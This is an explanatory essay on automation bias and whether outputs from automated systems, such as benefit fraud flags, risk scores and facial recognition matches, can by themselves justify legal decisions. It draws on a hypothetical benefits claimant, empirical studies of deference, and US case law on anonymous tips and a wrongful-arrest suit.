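# Automation bias and the limits of machine output as a ground for legal decisions

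## The problem: an output, a reviewer and a decision that must be justified

Courts, police forces and government offices now decide many cases after a computer system has reported a result, such as a match between a face and a photograph, the amount of alcohol in a driver's breath, or a benefit claim that looks wrong. Such a result is a machine output. A legal decision is an act by a court, an official or the police that changes a person's rights or liberty, such as an arrest, a conviction, a sentence or a debt notice. A reviewer, a person with the authority to accept or reject the output, usually sees it before the decision is made. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) point out in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* that many automated government systems are only partly automated in practice.

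Governments present the reviewer as a safeguard. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British benefits ministry, is testing an AI model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, for checking. The DWP has promised that staff will make all decisions. How much protection this offers depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the available information, and so repeat its errors. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) considers many risks of discrimination similar whether or not a person takes part in the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* gives the reason that someone without the time, context or skill to judge a case may simply "rubber stamp" the computer's answer.

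The promise also depends on what the output entitles a reviewer to do, even one who is alert, fair and in no hurry. That question has little to do with psychology. One answer is that the reviewer may use the output to decide where to look, but cannot justify a legal decision with it alone. This is plausible, but any version of it has to account for the fact that courts convict drivers based on breath readings.

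### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office pays Ruth Pettit a monthly sum, which falls by 55 pence for every pound she earns. The office's system compares the income that claimants declare with data from their banks. It finds six monthly payments of £400 into Pettit's account, none of which she declared. The system classes the £2,400 as income, works out an overpayment of £1,320 and flags her file. An official opens the file and sees the flag, the amount and a button that issues a demand for repayment. The official can close the case, write to Pettit with questions, or press the button.

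The money may be wages, a loan repayment from a brother, or a flatmate's half of the rent passing through Pettit's account. The account may also belong to another Ruth Pettit. The flag looks the same in all four cases.

Real schemes come close to this. Under the DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026), the department can require banks to report accounts that receive certain benefits and meet an indicator, such as a balance above £16,000, the upper limit for Universal Credit. Some people over the limit remain entitled because the rules disregard certain compensation payments. A bank can therefore report a balance correctly even though the claimant owes nothing.

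HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, acted on data about child benefit claimants without enough checks. About 23,000 families wrongly lost the benefit because data falsely indicated that they had emigrated, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026), which covers an inquiry by the National Audit Office. Short of experienced staff, HMRC had removed a check against payroll records, which might have shown that a parent was still working in Britain. The auditors still thought HMRC was right to look for innovative solutions, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026).

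### What systems report

Machine outputs differ in how directly they bear on the fact that a legal decision depends on. A measurement, such as a breath reading or a bank balance, quantifies a present state of affairs. A match links two records, faces or samples to one person but doesn't show what that person did. A risk score estimates how likely someone is to do something, based on how people with similar features behaved in the past. Some American judges see risk scores at sentencing. In Wisconsin, a program called COMPAS scored a defendant named Loomis, and the state's supreme court upheld the sentence because Loomis knew which factors the program considered. The program's maker kept the weight of each factor a trade secret, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the court never addressed this.

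A flag marks a case as meeting some condition and is often based on a score. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80. An investigator with both numbers and access to the system can change one fact at a time and see exactly when the result flips. Human judgement rarely permits this test, and someone who sees only the flag cannot run it.

Unlike other machine outputs, generated text already looks like a set of reasons. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers used language models, programs that produce text, to draft rulings like those of Poland's National Board of Appeal. Each draft included a justification that tied the facts to legal provisions in the style of the board's real judgments. The researchers limited the drafts to provisions and facts they had extracted beforehand, because models at the time tended to cite irrelevant or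 non-existent law.

### From suspicion to proof

Whether an output is enough depends on how the reviewer intends to use it. A lead is information that justifies further inquiry but not yet a decision. A ground is a fact or piece of evidence that counts towards meeting the legal standard for the decision, and the standard of proof sets how strong the grounds must be. These standards are ordered by how demanding they are, though their names and exact uses vary from country to country.

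| Standard | What the grounds must show | A decision it permits |
|---|---|---|
| No suspicion | Nothing about this person in particular | A random or routine check |
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that point towards this person | A brief police stop in the United States |
| Probable cause | A fair probability, which need not exceed one half | An arrest or a search warrant in the United States |
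| Balance of probability | That the claim is more likely true than not | A demand for repayment of a benefit |
| Clear and convincing evidence | That the claim is highly probable | Confinement in a psychiatric hospital in the United States |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | That no reasonable doubt remains | A criminal conviction |

Pettit's six payments could matter at several of these levels. The office may need no suspicion to include her claim in a routine review, but it must meet the balance of probability to demand £1,320 from her. A court could convict her of fraud over the same money only if it were satisfied beyond reasonable doubt.

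In its guide for officials who decide Universal Credit claims, the DWP tells them to base every decision on evidence and to ask which account of the facts is more likely. They must not give the claimant the benefit of the doubt, but they may find the evidence inconclusive and ask for more. Under HMRC's *Child Benefit Technical Manual*, the tax authority must initially prove that it can recover an overpayment. In separate guidance, HMRC accepts that once it has made an award, it must prove the case for changing or ending it. Under rules like these, the office has to prove its case, so Pettit does not have to disprove the flag.

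### Correct decisions and justified ones

A decision is correct if it fits the facts and the law, and justified if it rests on grounds that meet the standard. Most decisions are both, but a decision can be one without the other. If Pettit was earning wages all along, an official who pressed the button on seeing the flag made a correct decision without justification. Suppose instead that the official wrote to Pettit, got no reply, and then obtained a letter from an employer confirming the wages. If the employer had confused her with a colleague, the demand was justified but incorrect.

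Authorities sometimes withdraw decisions because they cannot justify them, without establishing whether the decisions were correct. The DWP has rescinded almost 200 penalties from 2023 to 2025, citing procedural errors and "insufficient evidence", according to Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026). Insufficient evidence does not rule out guilt, so some of the people who got their money back may have done what the DWP suspected.

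The justification can also lack the correct law. *RA v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* is a 2024 case in the Upper Tribunal, which hears benefit appeals on points of law. The ministry wanted £5,328.57 from a man after deciding that he had not sent enough evidence to support his claim. Its response to his appeal did not set out the correct law behind the first of its two decisions. In an earlier case that the tribunal compares with his, the response had lacked the evidence. Either omission leaves claimants with nothing definite to argue against, whether or not they owe the money.

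### The argument

Step by step, the claim that an output cannot by itself justify a legal decision runs like this:

1. A legal decision against a person needs grounds that meet the standard of proof, and the decision-maker must be able to state them so that the person can contest them.
2. "The system flagged her" describes what a system did. It bears on the person only together with facts about how the system works and how often it errs in cases like hers.
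3. A reviewer who has neither those facts nor any other grounds has nothing to state except the output.
4. So a decision that this reviewer takes on the output is unjustified, even when it happens to be correct.
5. The output can still justify an inquiry, because an inquiry needs less than a decision does.

The demand for contestable grounds in benefits decisions is long established in American law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York officials could not stop welfare payments until the recipient had received notice of the reasons and a chance to answer them in person, present evidence and question adverse witnesses. The official's conclusion must "rest solely on the legal rules and evidence adduced at the hearing", and the official should state the reasons and indicate the evidence, but need not write a full opinion. A person can hardly answer a test whose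 content is secret, yet the British government does not intend to publish exactly which indicators will trigger a report from a bank, according to the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG). A critic of premise 1 would say that a short notice naming the output, with a real chance to rebut it, gives the claimant everything that fairness requires.

To illustrate premise 2, suppose the same words appear on the screen in two offices. If 60 of every 100 flags like Pettit's are right in the first office, the flag is some support for the view that she probably had undeclared income. If only 30 are right in the second, most people in her position there owe nothing. Congress took a similar view of computer matching in 1988, when it amended the US *Privacy Act* to bar agencies from cutting a federal benefit because of a database match until they have independently verified the information. Where income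 is at issue, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person actually had access to it, and for what period. Checking access would reveal both Pettit's brother and her flatmate. But the same Act lets an agency skip verification for some simple data about benefits already paid, if there is "a high degree of confidence" in their accuracy, and a critic will ask why other reliable outputs should not be exempt too.

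The official with Pettit's file may be unable to get the missing facts from anyone. Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, describes AI as programming so complex that no human, however well informed, can predict its outcome. It may still be possible to measure how often a system errs, but somebody has to do so and pass on the result. Otherwise, reviewers must find their own grounds for a decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* objects that if there were enough staff to justify every decision as their own, nobody would need the automation. This objection does not hold where a system only selects cases, because staff then don't have to check all the others. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) offer a better basis for challenging premise 3. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, they advise barring people from interfering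 with a system that performs substantially better than they do. This suggests that the institution could hold the facts about reliability without the reviewer having to know them.

If the first three premises hold, premise 4 follows from what it means for a decision to be justified. British administrative law also supports it. An official who holds a power must actually exercise it, and Zerilli and colleagues conclude that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches that principle. Reliabilists, who hold that a method's reliability justifies its conclusions, will object. On their view, an official who follows a highly accurate system is justified even without being able to explain its accuracy.

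Premise 5 matches official policy in Britain. Under the DWP code, a bank's report carries no assumption of wrongdoing and indicates only that further enquiry may be necessary. Staff may not decide on entitlement from the report alone, and they must consider all the relevant information the ministry holds before they suspend a payment. A fraud investigation is a graver step than a check on whether a claim is accurate, and the ministry stated in a written answer to Parliament, *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation.

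Premise 5 is vulnerable because it assumes that an inquiry does the person little harm. *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, describes how inaccurate records led border staff to wrongly detain people for additional checks. A new watchlist system had gone live in October 2024 with no dedicated way to report mistakes, and in the first ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer change the records. In benefits cases, the harm may be a missed payment. While the bank-data power was still before Parliament, the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, objected that the promise of a human final decision did not protect people whose benefits officials suspend during an inquiry. The code's rule on suspensions partly answers that objection,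 but payments can still stop before anyone has established that they should.

An inquiry can also produce the grounds that the flag lacked, even if it uncovers no new facts. The DWP guide gives the example of a claimant who sold her business within the family and says she used the proceeds to pay its debts. Because she cannot document this, the official may infer that she probably still has the assets. If Pettit's brother repaid his loan in instalments and neither of them kept a record, a letter asking Pettit to prove it could leave her in the same position.

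## Automation bias: what it is and how strong it is

The formal definition of automation bias comes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. It describes people who use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", as quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*. A heuristic is a mental shortcut.

The definition covers two errors. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output despite information that contradicts it. If Ruth Pettit's file contained a letter from her brother about the loan, the official would make this error by demanding £1,320 without reading it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an official approves an unflagged claim although the claimant's letter mentions a new job. Commission errors are the greater worry in decisions against a person,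 but omission errors can also do harm. If a child-protection worker dismisses a call about an abused child because the risk score is low, the child stays in danger.

Both errors require that the person had, or could have obtained, information that contradicted the output. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, therefore argue that a good test of automation bias must give people such information. They also want a comparison with the same advice from a human expert, because people may defer to any professional-looking number, whether a machine or a person produced it.

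### Anchoring, reasonable trust and algorithm aversion

The comparison with a human expert helps to separate automation bias from anchoring, the pull of a number on later estimates, whatever its source. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, cites experiments in which professional judges showed anchoring without any algorithm. It also cites a 1975 study of bail in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If Pettit's official would accept £1,320 from a colleague's note as readily as from the system, automation is not the cause, but the demand is no better justified.

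Not every mistake that comes from following a machine is a sign of bias. Suppose a system is right in 95 of 100 cases and an official working alone is right in 80. An official who always follows the system makes 5 mistakes instead of 20, and it would be odd to call that a failing. The official does show automation bias if some of those 5 files contained a document that showed the output to be wrong and the official never opened it. How much checking is reasonable depends on how much effort it takes and what is at stake. For example, reading a letter takes a minute, while a wrong demand for payment can put a claimant in debt.

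The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe as a preference for human forecasters or decision-makers over algorithms. They think this preference looks like a serious mistake if the algorithm performs better, but not if people do. If nobody knows which performs better, it may or may not be a mistake. Its causes include a wish to stay in control, moral discomfort with machine judgement, and a habit of forgiving people's errors more readily than a machine's.

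*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that researchers have mostly studied automation bias and algorithm aversion in different kinds of task. Much of the work on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where someone could in principle establish the fact, while work on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions of what people will do. This matters in law because a face match or a flag for undeclared income concerns an existing fact, while a risk score is a prediction. Much of the research on courts is about risk scores, so even a firm finding that judges resist them might not hold for matches and flags.

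### From cockpits to clinics

In the late 1990s, Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues ran experiments, many in simulated cockpits, in which automated aids disagreed with other indicators. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, Skitka and colleagues concluded that automated cues make people less likely to think hard about the information they have or to look for more. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc take two explanations from this research: people assume automated systems are superior, and they avoid demanding mental work.

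In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained automation bias and complacency (the failure to monitor a system closely enough) as related effects of how people use their attention. In 2012, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed how often automation bias occurs, what influences it and what reduces it. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and they are at the end of a shift.

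Some of the largest effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps combine the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Even so, every radiologist could see the mammogram and could have disagreed with the suggestion. In another study, cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a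 quarter of cases.

Advice from language models can have a similar effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) reports a randomized study in which an advanced language model swayed physicians' diagnostic reasoning even when the model was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. It is uncertain how far the medical results apply to courts. A judge who receives a draft ruling can look up every provision it cites, but may make an omission error by not noticing one it leaves out.

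### Public officials and contrary evidence

Experiments on public decisions have found much less deference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands. Participants acted as board members of an invented secondary school that could keep only two of three new teachers. They saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

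| Date | Participants | Dismissed the lowest-scored teacher when an algorithm gave the score | Dismissed the lowest-scored teacher when experts gave the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among the citizens were small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the experts. They answered weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority used an algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for scrutiny and wrongly accused families of fraud. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap was no longer significant (6.9% for the algorithm against 8.8% for the experts). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc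 therefore attribute the extra distrust to the scandal.

These results are evidence against a general habit of deferring to algorithms, at least when a written evaluation contradicts the score on the same page. They are weaker evidence about an office where a reviewer has to look for the contrary information in another database. Participants also had no history with the scores, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials get used to systems that perform well. Participants had read that the scores were 95% accurate, so most of them arguably trusted the scores too little.

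An average can also hide deference that depends on who is being judged. In the March 2020 experiment, the researchers sometimes gave the lowest-scored teacher the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed that teacher in 12.3% of cases, against 8.6% when the surname was typically Dutch, and this difference did not depend significantly on whether the score came from an algorithm. The statistical evidence is thin, and the civil servants showed the reverse pattern, dismissing the teacher in 5.0% of cases with the Moroccan surname and 8.3% with the Dutch one. The pattern still deserves attention because, in the scandal itself, tax staff manually checked the claims that the algorithm flagged, and the Dutch data protection authority found both the automated selection and the staff's investigations discriminatory.

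A software fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues study real decisions made with some incorrect risk scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that displays a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool marks calls with the highest predicted risk that a child will have to leave home as mandatory investigations, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to turn one down. The fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so some scores were too high or too low. In a data set of 11,802 referrals, workers sent 66% of the marked calls for investigation, but only 57% of those marked by mistake.

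The workers did better still when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations largely supported their choices. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

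The evidence on commission errors is less reassuring. Outside the highest range of scores, the workers showed no such clear tendency to discount a score that was too high, and they sent most of the wrongly marked calls for investigation. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, because a score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model should have calculated, whether or not the child was safe. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers knew what the caller had said, could open the underlying records, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. They leave open whether newer staff would do as well.

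Reviewers who have no extra information can fail to improve on the recommendations they review. In a Swiss experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, most of them students, to predict American pupils' percentile ranks in a maths test. Each participant saw nine facts about a pupil and a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. One group had to accept the recommendation, while 184 participants could adjust it. These 184 changed 63% of the recommendations, but they changed only 60% of those with large errors (at least 26 percentiles), compared with 64% of the rest. When they changed a recommendation with a large error, they also adjusted it by less. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, slightly worse than the 17.4 for the group that had to accept the recommendations.

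Sele and Chugunova see automation bias in how far participants moved the recommendations they changed. They moved the model's recommendations less than the human ones, although the two were nearly identical. Participants neglected large errors equally for both sources, so automation bias does not explain that neglect. They had only the nine facts that the model had used, so they could not have known if a pupil did far better than those facts suggested. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, had information that the faulty scores lacked, and this may matter more than any difference in vigilance between students and professionals.

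### Judges and admissions officers

Judges respond to risk scores, but selectively. Virginia brought the scores into sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just on either side of the cutoff score for recommending an alternative punishment. Those who barely qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Defendants that close to the cutoff hardly differ, so the recommendation itself must have influenced the judges. Even so, fewer than half of the defendants with the recommendation got the alternative, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

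The judges often had a reason for departing from the score. Young defendants score high because youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a ground for leniency. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old less blameworthy can accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the scores neither detectably improved public safety nor reduced incarceration. Their simulations suggest that if judges had strictly followed the scores, there would have been less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young defendants.

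Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their review that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance by judges. They give particular weight to the first randomized field trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for pretrial decisions, followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates about reoffending did not differ significantly from those in the control group. The 70% figure cannot by itself show deference, because the judges might have made many of the same decisions anyway. The review gives strong reason to doubt that judges simply obey risk scores, but it covers few tools, nearly all of them American, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi themselves call for studies that follow judges for longer.

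A field experiment in American college admissions tested whether showing admissions officers a higher algorithmic score makes them more likely to admit an applicant. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models of similar accuracy that scored an applicant's chance of admission from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications to a selective university, they randomly chose which model's score to show the officers. The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

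That estimate is consistent with an effect of up to about 1 percentage point, which would still matter to these applicants because only about 4% of them got in. Most of the disagreements were also small, averaging about 1.5 points across all applicants. The university used the scores to help officers decide which applications to read early or look at again, not to admit or reject anyone automatically. The officers therefore treated the output much like a lead, and read the essays and recommendation letters before they decided.

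A high rate of overriding is not good in itself. In Virginia, judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges set harsher bail terms than recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they considered aggravating circumstances in the case reports. The weaker judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address predicted little.

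### The case that people trust machines too little

In *Robophobia*, the American law professor Andrew Keane Woods (2022) argues that legal scholars are worrying about the wrong bias, because people routinely prefer human decision-makers to machines that perform better. Patients prefer a human diagnosis even after hearing that the computer is more effective, and lawyers are reluctant to rely on software that finds relevant documents more accurately than people do. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl showed that statistical predictions had advantages over doctors' intuitions, but Woods observes that doctors still favour their intuitions. For Woods, the crucial question is whether a machine outperforms the current method, and a machine with flaws may still do so.

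If Woods is right, a rule that makes people second-guess every output could make decisions worse, as participants' adjustments did in Sele and Chugunova's experiment. But the same experiment is evidence against a general distrust of machines. Participants who had to accept the recommendation chose the model over an equally accurate person 66% of the time, and the share was 7 percentage points higher among those who could adjust it. Many of Woods' examples concern whether to use a machine at all, while automation bias concerns what people do once they have its output, so a court could reject an accurate tool while a benefits office follows a poor one without checking. Woods accepts that relying too much on badly designed machines would be a mistake. His test also requires someone to measure how well both the machine and the people perform, and an official who sees only a flag has neither figure.

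### What makes people defer more or less

Working conditions probably explain some of the variation in these results. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance. The radiologists' results suggest that experience reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it. It may also matter whether people form a view before they see the machine's output. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tests whether people judge guilt more accurately if they commit to a view before seeing a wrong output.

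Accountability reduces the bias in some settings. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, reports that people in flight simulations showed less automation bias when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Adding a second crew member made no difference, but teaching people about the bias and encouraging them to verify the system reduced it. If the same holds in a government office, a second signature on Pettit's demand would protect her less than a clear instruction to check where the money came from.

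How much people defer to a machine depends heavily on what they have to answer for. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble. The state also adopted a risk score for sex offenders that could only raise the recommended sentence, yet sex offenders' sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political attack if the offender reoffended. A flag can protect an official who acts on it in the same way. If Pettit's official must explain every flagged file they close but none of the demands they issue, being held accountable will make them more likely to issue a demand.

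Institutions can also make it harder to disagree with a score. Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, workers sent for investigation 58% of the calls that would have qualified as mandatory. Afterwards they sent 71%. The county introduced the score and the need for a supervisor's approval together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. Stevenson and Doleac expect that without a meaningful penalty for departing from a score, judges will pursue their own priorities. An office can therefore get staff to follow its flags more often by requiring an extra form, even if nobody trusts the system more than before.

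### Whether the argument needs the bias

The argument that an output cannot by itself justify a legal decision has five steps, and none of them relies on automation bias. Even if officials never deferred to a machine more than they should, an official who read Pettit's file with full attention and found only the flag would still not know where the £2,400 came from. A demand for repayment would not be automation bias in the strict sense, because there would be no contrary evidence to overlook. But it would still lack grounds unless the official knew how often such flags are right.

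The strength of the bias matters more to the claim that a human reviewer protects people from a system's errors. In the encouraging results, the reviewers all had information beyond the system's output. The Dutch participants had a written evaluation, the hotline workers had the call and the county's records, and the judges and admissions officers had a full file. These results support giving reviewers information that the system did not use, but offer little support for review by someone who sees only the output.

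A defender of automation could argue that if reviewers without further information make good recommendations worse, it may be better to stop them from interfering. Zerilli and colleagues advise this for systems that perform substantially better than people. But their advice can only apply where someone has measured the system's accuracy in similar cases, and that measurement would then be part of the grounds for the decision.

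## A lead and a ground: what an output permits the police to do

The flag on Ruth Pettit's file may lead an official to a payslip, and the payslip may then justify a demand for repayment. The demand would be just as sound if a random check had found the payslip. Police constantly rely on this distinction between a lead and a ground, because most investigations begin with a lead that could never justify an arrest, such as a rumour, a resemblance or an officer's feeling about a parked car. American courts have spent decades working out when a lead becomes enough to act on, and they are now applying their answers to facial recognition.

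### Discovery and justification

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach gave the distinction its usual names in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). The context of discovery is how someone arrives at an idea, and the context of justification is how they show others that the idea is well supported. He gave the example of a thinker who finds a theorem one way and presents it to the public another way. Psychologists may be interested in how the thinker found the theorem, but whether it is justified depends on the proof.

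Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, had already described his own work in similar terms in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), which defended the judicial hunch. After going through all the material in a hard case, he would brood over it and wait for "that intuitive flash of understanding" that connected the question with a decision. The legal argument came later, in the written opinion. Hutcheson wrote fondly of Judge Bridlegoose, a character in Rabelais who studies the papers in every case and then throws dice. A higher court upholds Bridlegoose's judgments for decades, until his eyesight fails and he misreads a throw.

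In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the American philosopher Richard Wasserstrom argued that how a judge reached a decision is a separate question from whether the decision is justified, so published reasons matter even if judges decide by hunch. He imagined a scientist who finds a cancer vaccine by writing a thousand chemical combinations on slips of paper and drawing one from a hat. Whether to accept the vaccine would depend on how it performed in trials, not on how it was chosen. Like those trials, a judge's opinion has to justify the result, which it does by showing that the result follows from the law and the facts. It need not describe how the judge first thought of it.

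On this view, the police may look for suspects with software that nobody fully understands, or even that is rather poor, as long as they then establish the case by other means. But Wasserstrom's reply works only if the justification is a test that the idea could fail. A useless vaccine fails its trial whatever the scientist hopes, but a detective who already has a face in mind may find that a blurred video seems to fit it, and a witness who is shown the machine's pick may come to remember that face. How the police found evidence can also matter in American law. Courts often exclude evidence from an illegal search, however convincing it is.

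### Anonymous tips

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, this ordinarily means that the police need a warrant and probable cause. Long before facial recognition, courts had to decide whether a tip from an unknown person could establish probable cause. Such a tip resembles the output of an unexplained system because both point to someone and may be right, but nobody can question the source.

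In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police in a Chicago suburb had received an unsigned letter accusing Lance and Sue Gates of dealing drugs. The writer predicted that Sue would drive to Florida, leave the car to be loaded with drugs, and fly home, and that Lance would fly down and drive it back. A detective found that Lance had booked a flight to West Palm Beach. Federal agents watched him arrive, go to a motel room in his wife's name, and head north the next morning in a car with a woman. A judge issued a warrant, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

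The Supreme Court upheld the search. It agreed that the letter alone could not have established probable cause, because it contained almost nothing to show that the writer was honest or how the writer knew. The checks made up for this by confirming travel plans that a stranger could not easily have predicted. The Court also dropped an older rule that the police must separately establish an informant's truthfulness and source of knowledge. Judges now weigh all the circumstances together, and strength on one point can make up for weakness on another. The letter was wrong that Sue would fly back; she drove back with her husband. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought this mistake made it unreasonable to rely on the letter.

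The police had confirmed much less in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An anonymous caller told Miami-Dade police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found three Black men there, one of them, 15-year-old J.L., in a plaid shirt. They frisked him and found a gun. The Court unanimously held the search unlawful, because a tip must be "reliable in its assertion of illegality, not just in its tendency to identify" someone. Finding the gun did not make the search lawful, since the police must justify a search by what they knew before they began it.

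With facial recognition, the doubt is usually about who committed the crime rather than, as in *J.L.*, whether there was one. A bank's camera, for example, may leave little doubt that somebody committed fraud but plenty about who it was. If a search produces a name, the police can confirm that the person exists and lives at the listed address, but this doesn't connect him with the bank, just as the plaid shirt didn't connect J.L. with a gun. Useful corroboration would be surprising if the person were innocent, such as the stolen money in his account or a phone record that places him at the bank.

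A single uncorroborated report can still sometimes justify a stop. In *Navarette v. California* (2014), five of the nine justices allowed the police to stop a pickup truck after an anonymous emergency caller reported that it had just run her off the road. They considered the report reliable partly because she claimed to have witnessed the event and the emergency system could trace calls. *Kansas v. Glover* (2020) involved something closer to a machine output. A deputy ran a truck's number plate through a database, which showed that the owner's licence had been revoked. He did not check who was driving. Eight justices held that he could stop the truck, because owners usually drive their own vehicles and nothing suggested that someone else was driving this one. A database record can therefore supply most of the grounds for a brief stop. But the stop required only reasonable suspicion, and the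 record contained a simple fact on which the suspected offence directly depended.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

A federal judge in Kentucky applied the Fourth Amendment to a face match in November 2026. Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence, was looking for a man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank. A facial recognition match led him to Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was arrested and jailed. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when the cheque was presented. Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution, and Kilmer asked the court to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge ruled for Osorio and let the suit proceed.

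According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's police policy treats facial recognition only as a source of leads and does not let it establish a suspect's identity by itself. Such policies are common enough that templates exist. One from the Kentucky League of Cities (2023), an association of local governments, states that the process "does not by itself establish probable cause" for an arrest or a search warrant. A police department's policy does not define what the Constitution requires, so breaking it does not automatically make an arrest unlawful, but the policy makes it harder for a detective to claim that he thought a match was proof.

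Judge Chad Meredith gave two reasons. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also wrote that there was "good reason" to believe the judge who issued the warrant would not have done so if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he had concluded that Osorio was the man at the bank. The first reason concerns the strength of the grounds and the second concerns candour, so a detective could describe the match honestly and still have too little for an arrest.

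Kilmer denies doing anything wrong, and the ruling does not establish that he did. When a defendant asks for dismissal at this stage, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. If Kilmer turns out to have had other evidence, the result could change.

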